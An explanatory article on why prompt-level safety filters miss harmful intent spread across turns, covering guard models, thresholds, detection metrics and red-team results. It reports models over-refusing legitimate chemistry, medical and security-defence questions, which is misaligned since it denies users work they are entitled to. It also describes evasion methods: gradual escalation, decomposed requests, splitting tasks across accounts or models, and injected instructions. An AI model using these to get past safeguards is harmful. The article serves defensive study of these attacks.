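# Do prompt-level safety filters protect AI systems when harmful intent is spread over several turns?

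## What is a prompt filter, and what would count as protection?

A prompt filter is a program that reads a single incoming message and decides whether to pass it to an AI system. That system may be a chatbot built on a large language model, a company's own application, or an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around that training. A filter gives operators a separate check that they can adjust or replace without changing the model.

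Some harmful aims do not appear in any single message. Suppose someone who wants a remote job under a false identity asks a chatbot to write a cover letter for a job listing, then to edit a CV, and later to help answer interview questions. Honest applicants often make the same three requests.

The example is a simplified version of real events. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described users who generated CVs, online profiles and cover letters tailored to particular job listings, and who invented referees to vouch for the applicants. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) covers a later wave, in which people also used OpenAI's models for coding assignments and live interview questions. Some asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country, which is suspicious on its own, unlike a request for a cover letter. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations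 Against Covert Misuse*, treat the scheme as a decomposed request, a harmful task split into parts that each look acceptable alone. The harm is context-dependent, meaning that a reader can see it only by considering the message alongside what surrounds it.

### Where the filter sits

In a plain chatbot, the user sends a message, the filter checks it, and if the message passes, the model writes a reply. Many operators also check the reply before the user receives it.

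An agent produces much more traffic. After one user message, the model may call a tool (to send an email or run a command, for example), read the result, and repeat this for dozens of steps. A filter on the user's messages checks none of this, so it misses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. It also misses any harmful tool calls the agent then makes.

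OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents, describes input guardrails that check the user's request, output guardrails that check the final answer, tool guardrails that check the arguments and results of a tool call, and a pause for human approval before sensitive actions such as cancelling an order. When several agents hand work to one another, the input guardrail runs only for the first agent and the output guardrail only for the agent that produces the final output. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. Developers can also run the input check in parallel with the model to save time, but the model may then start working before the check finishes.

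### The main kinds of filter

The simplest filters are lists of words and patterns. *Create your guardrail*, a guide to a commercial filtering product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes exact-match word filters and custom patterns for things like account numbers. A rule against the phrase "false identity" blocks any message that contains it, whether a fraudster or a novelist wrote it, but lets through the same request in other words.

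Small trained classifiers generalise better. People label thousands of messages as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the written policy behind the labels and can only infer it from the examples. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

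Guard models are language models trained to label messages or replies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one family. The model's instructions contain a task definition, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the dialogue so far and the required answer format. The model then writes out a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, including pairs with near-identical wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. The pairs were meant to keep the model from learning to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

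An operator can also give a policy to a general-purpose language model and ask it for a judgement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is between this approach and a guard model. OpenAI trained it for classification, but the operator supplies the policy with each request and so can change it in minutes. The model is slower and uses more computing power than a small classifier, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. OpenAI itself combines the two methods, using small classifiers to pick out content that deserves attention and a slower reasoning model to review it. In some of its launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

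Any of these techniques can serve as a prompt filter if it judges one incoming message by itself. Qwen3Guard, for example, is a prompt filter when the operator gives it only the latest message, but it is something broader when the operator includes the earlier dialogue.

### From a score to a decision

Most filters other than word lists produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking a prompt. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested such a filter using Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies. They placed it in front of a small open model and sent in 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which contain alarming words. Blocking prompts that scored 0.5 or above reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from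 1.2% to 10.8%. The filter blocked "What is suicide?", for example, which scored 0.59.

They then tried a rule with a middle band. It passed prompts scoring below 0.3 and blocked those scoring 0.9 or above. For anything in between, the model wrote a reply, which Jev then scored. The reply to the question about suicide scored 0.03 and reached the user. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 4.0%, while answers to harmful prompts rose to 5.6%. Both rules used the same prompt scores and differed only in the policy for acting on them.

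Commercial products often use named levels instead of a numerical threshold. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter set to "low" strength blocks only content that the classifier marks as harmful with high confidence, while a filter set to "high" also blocks content marked as harmful with low confidence.

These settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples. When they counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as safe, the model caught 46.75% of the unsafe samples. When they counted it as unsafe, the model caught 83.97% and moved from tenth place to first. Their precision figures imply that the share of safe samples it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 7% to about 46%. Most of the benchmark's labels came from an automatic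 toxicity score, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though a shift this large is hard to dismiss.

### How much a safeguard can see

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by what it views, how often it evaluates, how it scores what it views, and the threshold it applies to the score. What it views matters most when a request is spread over several turns, and this view can widen in steps.

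A prompt filter has the narrowest view, one message. In the job example it reads a request for a cover letter and finds nothing to object to. A sequential monitor judges the messages of a conversation together as they accumulate. It would have all three requests in front of it, which still look like an ordinary job hunt unless something clashes, for instance a different name on the CV and in the interview notes. Adding the replies brings in what the system has actually produced, perhaps a work history that the model made up on request. (A classifier that judges a reply together with the input that led to it is an exchange classifier.)

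A stateful monitor looks beyond a single conversation and records everything an account has done. This can reveal forty CVs under a dozen names where a single conversation might show only one CV. The broadest monitoring covers many accounts at once and can find the same invented employer in applications from supposedly unconnected people. OpenAI wrote that the operators' use of AI at each stage of their scheme also increased their exposure, because it let the company see the whole workflow.

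In this example, reading the rest of the conversation may not help much. The application is fraudulent because of who the applicant is, and the applicant has no reason to reveal that in the chat. Other harmful tasks become recognizable within a few messages. A filter with a wider view also needs more storage and computing, and it reduces users' privacy, as Pramod and colleagues acknowledge when they describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users.

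### Measures

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that a safeguard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test at the 0.5 threshold, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, a detection rate of 96.9%, and 24 of the 250 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 9.6%. The other refusals of harmless prompts came from the model behind Jev.

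Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

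The AUC can mislead about how useful a detector is in practice, because an operator has to pick one threshold and can tolerate few false alarms. For example, a detector that ranks 80% of harmful items above every harmless item and the other 20% below all of them has an AUC of 0.80, and it can catch 80% of harmful items with no false alarms. A detector that ranks every harmful item above 80% of the harmless items but below the remaining 20% also has an AUC of 0.80, yet it catches no harmful items at any threshold that flags fewer than 20% of harmless ones.

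Real detectors show milder versions of this. The table includes two monitors of AI agents that Pramod and colleagues tested on decomposed requests, and one detector of AI-generated images from *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing such detectors.

| Detector | AUC | Harmful or fake items caught | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | at most 10% | Pramod and colleagues |
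| Scores the agent's action in light of the conversation | 0.911 | 93.7% | at most 10% | Pramod and colleagues |
| LASTED, an image detector, at its default threshold | 0.81 | 12% | under 0.05% | *REALIS* |

The two agent monitors have similar AUCs, yet one misses more than three times as many harmful tasks as the other. LASTED ranks images fairly well but scores nearly all of them, real and fake, below the default threshold, so a lower threshold would recover part of the loss. For these reasons, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection rates at fixed false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Harmless prompts dominate real traffic, so even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable.

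The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the harmful result. It measures the whole system, while the detection rate measures only the filter. Of the 22 harmful prompts that Jev let through, the model answered 17. Even when the model answers, the attacker may not get harmful content. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful prompts and found that 34 contained harmful content and six were safe. A survey of agent security, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), finds that input and output filters generally reduce the attack success rate on curated datasets of jailbreaks (phrasings that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent) and prompt injections. Attackers can also use prompts that are not in those datasets.

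Misuse uplift measures how much the system adds to what an attacker could do anyway. Brown and colleagues define it for a set of harmful tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*),

where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks that the attacker completes by attacking a strong, guarded model, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when the attacker simply asks. If the weak model manages 40 tasks in 100 and the attack on the strong one manages 55, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Free models already write passable cover letters, so the uplift for that part of the job fraud may be close to zero even if the filter stops nothing.

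### Four meanings of protection

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. Arguments about prompt filters often skip this step, so "protection" comes to mean at least four different things.

Protection can mean blocking careless or unskilled users, such as the person who openly asks for help getting hired under a false name. A high detection rate on plainly harmful messages is good evidence of this kind of protection. But unskilled users can be patient. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it,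 which leaves plenty of time to try again after a refusal.

Protection can also mean making a skilled attacker spend more time or money, or lose more accounts. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this with a red team, people the developer pays to evade its safeguards, by plotting how many harmful requests each member gets fulfilled against the time spent. AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, but the expert time it needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Such results measure a developer's safeguards as a whole, so they do not isolate the prompt filter's contribution.

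Making safeguards harder to evade reduces harm only if it changes what people go on to do. A job fraudster whom a chatbot turns away may write the letter without it, which leaves the employer no better off. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate the risk that would exist without the AI assistant, using the time a harmful project takes and the time novices are willing to give it. They then estimate the risk with the assistant available, counting the hours spent evading safeguards, and take the difference. The developer must keep this added risk below a threshold it has set in advance, which need not be zero. By this measure, a 40-fold increase in evasion time can make little difference. If evasion used to take fifteen minutes, it now takes ten hours, which is unlikely to deter someone prepared to spend two weeks.

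In the strictest sense, protection means a guarantee that no harm gets through. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) formalizes this for a guard that reads both the prompt and the model's output. Such a guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output on every prompt, *permissive* if it passes every permitted output, and *exact* if it does both. Soundness alone is trivial, since a guard can achieve it by blocking everything. A filter that rejected every request about a CV would stop honest applicants as well as the fraudulent one, so a guarantee is useful only if ordinary requests still get through.

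## What does screening single prompts stop, and what does it cost?

The strongest evidence that filters can hold off skilled attackers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers placed around Claude, one on its input and one on its output, to keep people without scientific training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs a long series of detailed answers and cannot easily check them, so the team concentrated on universal jailbreaks and accepted that the classifiers might let an occasional answer through.

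### Classifiers trained from written rules

The team began with a "constitution", a set of written rules listing restricted and permitted topics. The version for chemical weapons restricts topics such as acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals, and permits topics such as school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies on each topic. The team translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote some of it in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a topic in many wordings. They also added ordinary harmless questions.

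Adding the examples written from the permitted topics improved detection by over 40%, probably because a classifier that has seen little ordinary chemistry gives it high scores. The operator then has to raise the threshold to let students' chemistry questions through, which also lets some attacks through.

The input classifier is a language model that the team fine-tuned to classify the input before Claude starts to reply. The output classifier scores the reply after each token (a word or part of one). Each score estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the score crosses a threshold.

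### How the system held up

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. Of 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. In well over 3,000 hours of attempts (the central estimate is 4,720), nobody submitted a single jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When only fully detailed answers counted, the most successful participant got six questions answered across all their attempts. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

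The team then built a smaller version for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds. They tested it on machine-generated jailbreak attempts, including kinds kept out of training. Claude alone refused 14% of them, and the system with both classifiers refused over 95%. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. It amounted to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

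In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. It also notes that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal operation it could have patched them. Both points are fair, but the results still suggest that the classifiers make attacks take more work rather than guarantee protection.

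Expensive may be enough for some purposes, and Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose a weapons project has a number of steps that must all succeed. With fully detailed answers a novice gets each step right 95% of the time, and with half the detail 50% of the time. Going by their most successful red teamer, they assume that the guarded model gives full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then

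0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95<sup>10</sup>, about 60%, to 0.77<sup>10</sup>, about 7%. Over fifty steps it becomes negligible. The model favors the safeguard in one respect, because it treats each step as a single independent try. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a novice whose experiment fails can ask again.

Anthropic has since replaced this system with the one described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new system adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

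### The input classifier's share of the credit

The 95% figure measures the combined effect of both classifiers and Claude's own training, not prompt filtering alone. Sharma and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of prompt filtering when they ran a random sample of prompts from the HackerOne test against different combinations of safeguards. The attack success rate was about 14% with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. By that count, the input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that had got past the model's training.

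The order of the steps makes this large share look better than it should, because the input classifier was added first and is credited with every attack that each classifier would have stopped on its own. The prompts are also unusual. Their writers knew that classifiers were in use and had often softened their questions, so much that even a model with no safety training gave a qualifying answer only about 16% of the time.

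More importantly for requests spread over several turns, this input classifier is broader than a prompt filter. It receives the whole dialogue so far, with instructions to check whether any turn requests or provides restricted information. A filter that reads only the latest message would have less context, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse it would do.

Screening only the replies would take less computation. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues used for their estimates, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. The input classifier therefore processes about 97% of the text screened and accounts for nearly all of the extra computation.

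### Guard models on single prompts

Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject and are not sold separately. Most operators who want a filter choose a guard model that covers many kinds of harm, and researchers usually test these models on one prompt at a time.

Good guard models catch nearly all openly harmful requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard both score about 99 on two sets of such requests, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench.

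Guards classify other prompts differently, partly because the people who label those prompts disagree. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe raises its score on some benchmarks and lowers it on others. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 for the largest version uses whichever setting does better on each benchmark. An operator has to pick one setting, and either one averages about 86, level with the older WildGuard.

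*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also finds the leading guards close together, with F1 scores between 82.8 and 84.9 on prompts and replies combined. They differ more on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard correctly classified only 77% of these prompts, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified about 95% but caught less of the real harm elsewhere. Threshold settings alone don't explain some of these differences. In one test set in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper that also tests its authors' own guard, Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of harmless items and missed 43% of harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard, which is the same size, flagged 3% and missed 10%.

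Results also depend on the type of harm. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, where the weakest guard caught only 16% of unsafe samples, the 14 models caught an average of 78% of samples involving suicide and self-harm, 71% of those involving violence and only 43% of those involving threats. Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of samples in the categories the researchers class as explicit and 83% in the implicit ones. They take this as a sign that it relies on keywords. Larger models did no better than small ones.

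The absolute figures probably understate how well the guards work, because most of the samples are sentence openings from the web, and a guard built to judge requests may reasonably pass a rude sentence that contains no request. The ranking of categories is easier to believe, since whether words are a threat often depends on who is speaking to whom.

Filters are also weak against instructions hidden in web pages, which is a serious problem when the filter protects an agent. In one test in *WebAgentGuard* (2026), a version of Llama Guard that can read images caught 4% of the instructions placed in pop-ups. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier built to detect prompt injection, caught 2%.

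### Unfamiliar wording

Guards may have been trained on public test prompts or similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) checked for this by writing 145 new prompts, nearly all harmful, and comparing how ten guards performed on these and on 1,300 public ones. The table shows five of the ten guards, and its second and third columns cover both sets of prompts together.

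| Guard model | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts caught | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

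The guard that scored highest on public prompts scored 57 points lower on new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it was right only about half the time on either set. It also answered the harmful request instead of labelling it in 11% of its responses. Requests framed as ordinary business got through most often, and no guard caught more than a quarter of them.

With so few new prompts, the figures in the last column have a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is far too small to explain the drop. Contamination of the training data is one possible cause, but the new prompts may also be harder to flag, because Young deliberately gave them a plausible professional setting and no alarming words. In one example, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks about the process for being added to a customer's vendor database. Either a fraudster or a real vendor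 might send that message, so a guard that let it through arguably made no mistake, given only that message.

### Why operators keep the check separate

Training a model well may not remove the need for a filter, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply with it. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested open models on 800 requests for phishing material. Gemma 2 27B, one of the models that had done well at labelling such requests, still complied with 35% of those for web-based phishing and 75% of those for telephone scripts. Similarly, *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, by Liu, He and colleagues, found that small classifiers reading a model's internal activations could often identify a harmful prompt even when the model went on to answer it. A separate filter avoids this problem because it only classifies requests and does not have to answer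 them.

Keeping the classifiers separate from the main model also makes repairs quicker. When Sharma and colleagues noticed a weakness, they could revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without collecting data by hand. An operator can do that in days, whereas changing the main model means rechecking everything else the model does. Updating gpt-oss-safeguard is even faster, but it makes many mistakes when it has to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports scores on that task of 46.3% for the larger version and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal reviewing model.

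The last advantage of a prompt filter is that it can finish before the model starts replying. An output classifier checks the reply as it reaches the user, and in 1.17% of the jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues examined, it cut the reply off too late to keep harmful content back. Filtering first matters more with an agent, because nobody can recall an email that the agent has sent. Screening the prompt first usually adds little delay. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a median of 63 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3.

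### Why the operator cannot just lower the threshold

Faced with a filter that misses things, an operator might want to make it stricter. The difficulty is that harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful and that the filter catches 90 of them. The share of its flags that are correct, known as precision, is

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

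where *π* is the share of conversations that are harmful (here 0.0001), *d* is the detection rate (0.9) and *f* is the false-positive rate. Since almost every conversation is harmless, *f* dominates the result.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
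| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which few guard models approach, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong. Suppose the operator then lowers the threshold to catch five of the ten harmful conversations that still get through. If that raises the false-positive rate to 1%, it adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 1,800 for each extra harmful conversation caught.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the only result is one refused message, many operators would tolerate a false alarm in 0.1% of conversations. If a human reviewer has to spend five minutes on each flagged conversation, 1,000 false alarms take about 83 hours to clear and 100,000 take more than 8,000 hours. If each flag closes an account, the operator bans eleven innocent people for every guilty one.

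The example's numbers are invented, but the gravest real harm does seem to be rare. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic could not be certain that any of the people involved intended harm. Some flags therefore stay doubtful even after an investigation, so dividing them all into correct flags and false alarms makes the operator's task look easier than it is.

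Benchmarks understate the share of flags that would be wrong in ordinary use because they contain so much harmful content. More than half of the samples that Harsh and colleagues used are unsafe, and 69% of Qwen3Guard's flags on them were correct at its strict setting. With the same detection and false-positive rates, the million conversations above would produce 84 correct flags and about 460,000 false alarms. The true number of false alarms would be lower because ordinary traffic contains far less toxic language than that benchmark. But Qwen3Guard still flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts in Young's test, most of which were everyday chat messages.

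For this reason, careful developers first set a limit on false alarms, then see how much harm they can catch within it. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks while raising the refusal rate on a collection of real multi-turn conversations by no more than half a percentage point. Their system had an easier task than a general guard model because it had to recognise only one rare subject and could ignore insults, self-harm and fraud.

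### Who gets turned away

False alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles the harm a filter looks for. The chemical-weapons version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on average, but by 3.4 points on ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemist doing advanced work could therefore be refused every day even when the overall refusal rate is low. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of these false alarms come from using a small, cheap model to judge difficult science.

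Refusal rates on medical questions vary widely. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight benchmarks, at rates between 8.0% and 99.4%. The model refused some medical exam questions and almost always declined to diagnose rare metabolic diseases from patient descriptions. The study could not determine what triggered the refusals, so it is unclear whether a filter was responsible. Explicit refusals were rare in *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, where GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

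The conflict is harder to avoid for security staff, because defenders and attackers discuss the same flaws in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 requests from an authorised competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused 12.2% of these requests. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Explicit authorisation did not remove the effect. These refusals came from the models themselves, and a separate filter might be better at telling defenders from attackers. But it would work from the same message, which often contains no proof of which side the sender is on.

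## How does a harmful request pass a filter that reads one message at a time?

A message can leave out which side the sender is on, what the sender asked a minute earlier, and which other requests belong to the same plan. As a harmless example, suppose an operator wants to stop people from planning surprise parties, and its filter blocks every message that openly asks for help with one.

### Messages that depend on earlier ones

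A user asks for ways to celebrate a friend's birthday. The chatbot suggests a dinner, a surprise party and a day trip, and the user asks for a detailed plan for the dinner. The next message reads "Now do the same for the second item." A filter that reads only that message cannot identify the second item. The words "surprise party" appear only in the chatbot's reply, so even a filter that read all the user's messages would miss them. Blocking every message of this kind would also block many ordinary follow-ups.

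*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) points out that designers of dialogue systems have long distinguished between keeping a running record of a conversation and scoring each message in isolation. A prompt filter scores each message but keeps no record of the conversation.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave three open models harmful and harmless conversations and measured how well each model's internal activations separated the two. The separation was strongest when the model had the whole conversation and generally weaker when it had only the latest message, so some of the evidence of harm was in earlier messages, which a single-message filter doesn't read. The separation also grew as conversations went on. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly, which would give a prompt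 filter its best chance near the end. They did not test any filters, though.

### Gradual escalation

Another user starts with birthday traditions, moves on to party food, then asks how twenty people can wait quietly in a small flat. Each message goes only slightly further than the one before. Detecting where the conversation is heading requires reading the messages in order, but the filter reads each one separately.

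Russinovich and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 and named it Crescendo. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) summarizes it as a conversation in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content arrives only after enough shared context has built up.

The rating scale in *TRACE* (2026), a method for judging whole conversations, helps show which messages a prompt filter could catch. One grade is for conversations that are clearly heading towards harm, although a natural answer to the latest message would still be harmless. The next grade up is for messages that nobody could answer properly without producing harmful content, however innocent the wording. A prompt filter has some chance of catching a message at the higher grade, because the message usually has to describe what the sender wants. At the lower grade, the message contains nothing harmful for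 the filter to detect. Letting it through does little damage in itself, but the operator loses an early chance to step in.

### Decomposed requests

A third user is planning a surprise party but never mentions it. They ask for a cake recipe for twenty, then for a place to hire folding chairs, then for an excuse to keep a friend out of her flat until eight.

Pramod and colleagues define decomposition formally. A user with a harmful aim *h* splits it into sub-requests *q*<sub>1</sub>, …, *q*<sub>k</sub> such that

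*q*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *q*<sub>k</sub> ⊨ *h*, but *q*<sub>i</sub> ⊭ *h* for every *i*,

where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The harmful tasks in their benchmark have between three and thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

The definition is about what each part accomplishes, not how it looks. Asking for an excuse to keep someone away from home isn't enough to produce a surprise party, but a strict filter might still block the request because it looks suspicious. A request can therefore fit the definition and still fail to pass the filter.

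Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, add that the parts are not enough without a structure that joins them. They write a forbidden text as *w* = *S*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e*<sub>n</sub>), where the *e*<sub>i</sub> are permitted pieces and *S* is the way they fit together. The filter has neither the other pieces nor *S*, which may exist only in the user's head. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, from fiction in which several robots each carry out a step that seems innocent to them and together poison someone.

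The need for *S* also limits the method. A user can get any letter of the alphabet from a chatbot, but must already know the forbidden text to arrange the letters, so the chatbot contributes nothing. Most real cases are less extreme, and Glukhov and colleagues think the risk has to be judged case by case. The misuse uplift depends on how much of the difficulty is in getting the pieces rather than in knowing how to combine them.

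Some agent systems split requests themselves, with one model dividing the user's task into subtasks and handing them to another model that operates the computer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 27.9% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet received the original instructions and 79.1% when it received the full list of subtasks instead. Rewriting the task as steps had obscured its purpose, even though the model had every step.

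### Parts in separate conversations, accounts or models

The party planner can also ask about the cake on Monday and the chairs in a new conversation on Tuesday, and a friend can ask for the excuse from another account. A filter that read each conversation in full would still find only one part of the plan in each, with nothing to link it to the others.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how rival AI developers sent Claude large numbers of prompts to train their own models on its answers. One typical prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data. Anthropic says this prompt may seem benign on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The harm came from the volume, which a filter can't detect by reading a single message.

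If a user sends the parts of a harmful request to different companies' models, no single company receives them all. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may use different models at different stages of their work. The 2025 report of the same name describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

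Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models together can complete malicious tasks that neither can reliably complete alone. Many such tasks can be split into hard but harmless parts and easy but malicious ones. If the malicious parts go to a weaker model, the capable, well-guarded model may never receive a request that its filter ought to stop. In one test, the models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded at most about 3% of the time alone, but 43% of the time in combination. The gain was smaller when the weaker model could already do much of the task. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25% alone to 31% with Claude's help. Another language model graded the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the jump from 3% to 43%.

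| How the aim is spread | What a prompt filter lacks | Where that information is |
|---|---|---|
| A message refers to an earlier one | What the message refers to | Earlier messages and replies |
| Gradual escalation | The direction of the conversation | The earlier messages, in order |
| Decomposed request in one conversation | The other parts and how they fit together | The rest of the conversation, or only the user's head |
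| Parts in separate conversations, accounts or models | The other parts, how many there are, and who sent them | Other conversations and accounts, or another company's records |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, classify multi-turn attacks by how the attacker organises the attempt, and stress that one attempt can combine several methods. In one type, the attacker keeps the same goal and tries a new approach after each refusal. A filter without memory cannot connect a new attempt to the earlier refusals. *SoK* concludes that a monitor needs the whole session to recognise escalation or repeated attempts, and must link sessions when the attacker divides the work between them.

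### The same message gets the same answer

The weakness in all these cases is that a prompt filter computes its score from the message alone. Two identical messages therefore get the same score, or the same chance of each score if the filter has some randomness in it. If a party planner and a caterer both write "Please suggest a cake for twenty people," the operator has to block both or let both through, wherever the threshold is set. Retraining the filter can change the score, but it will still be the same for both people.

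If malicious users sent exactly the same mix of messages as honest ones, the detection rate would equal the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC would be 0.5.

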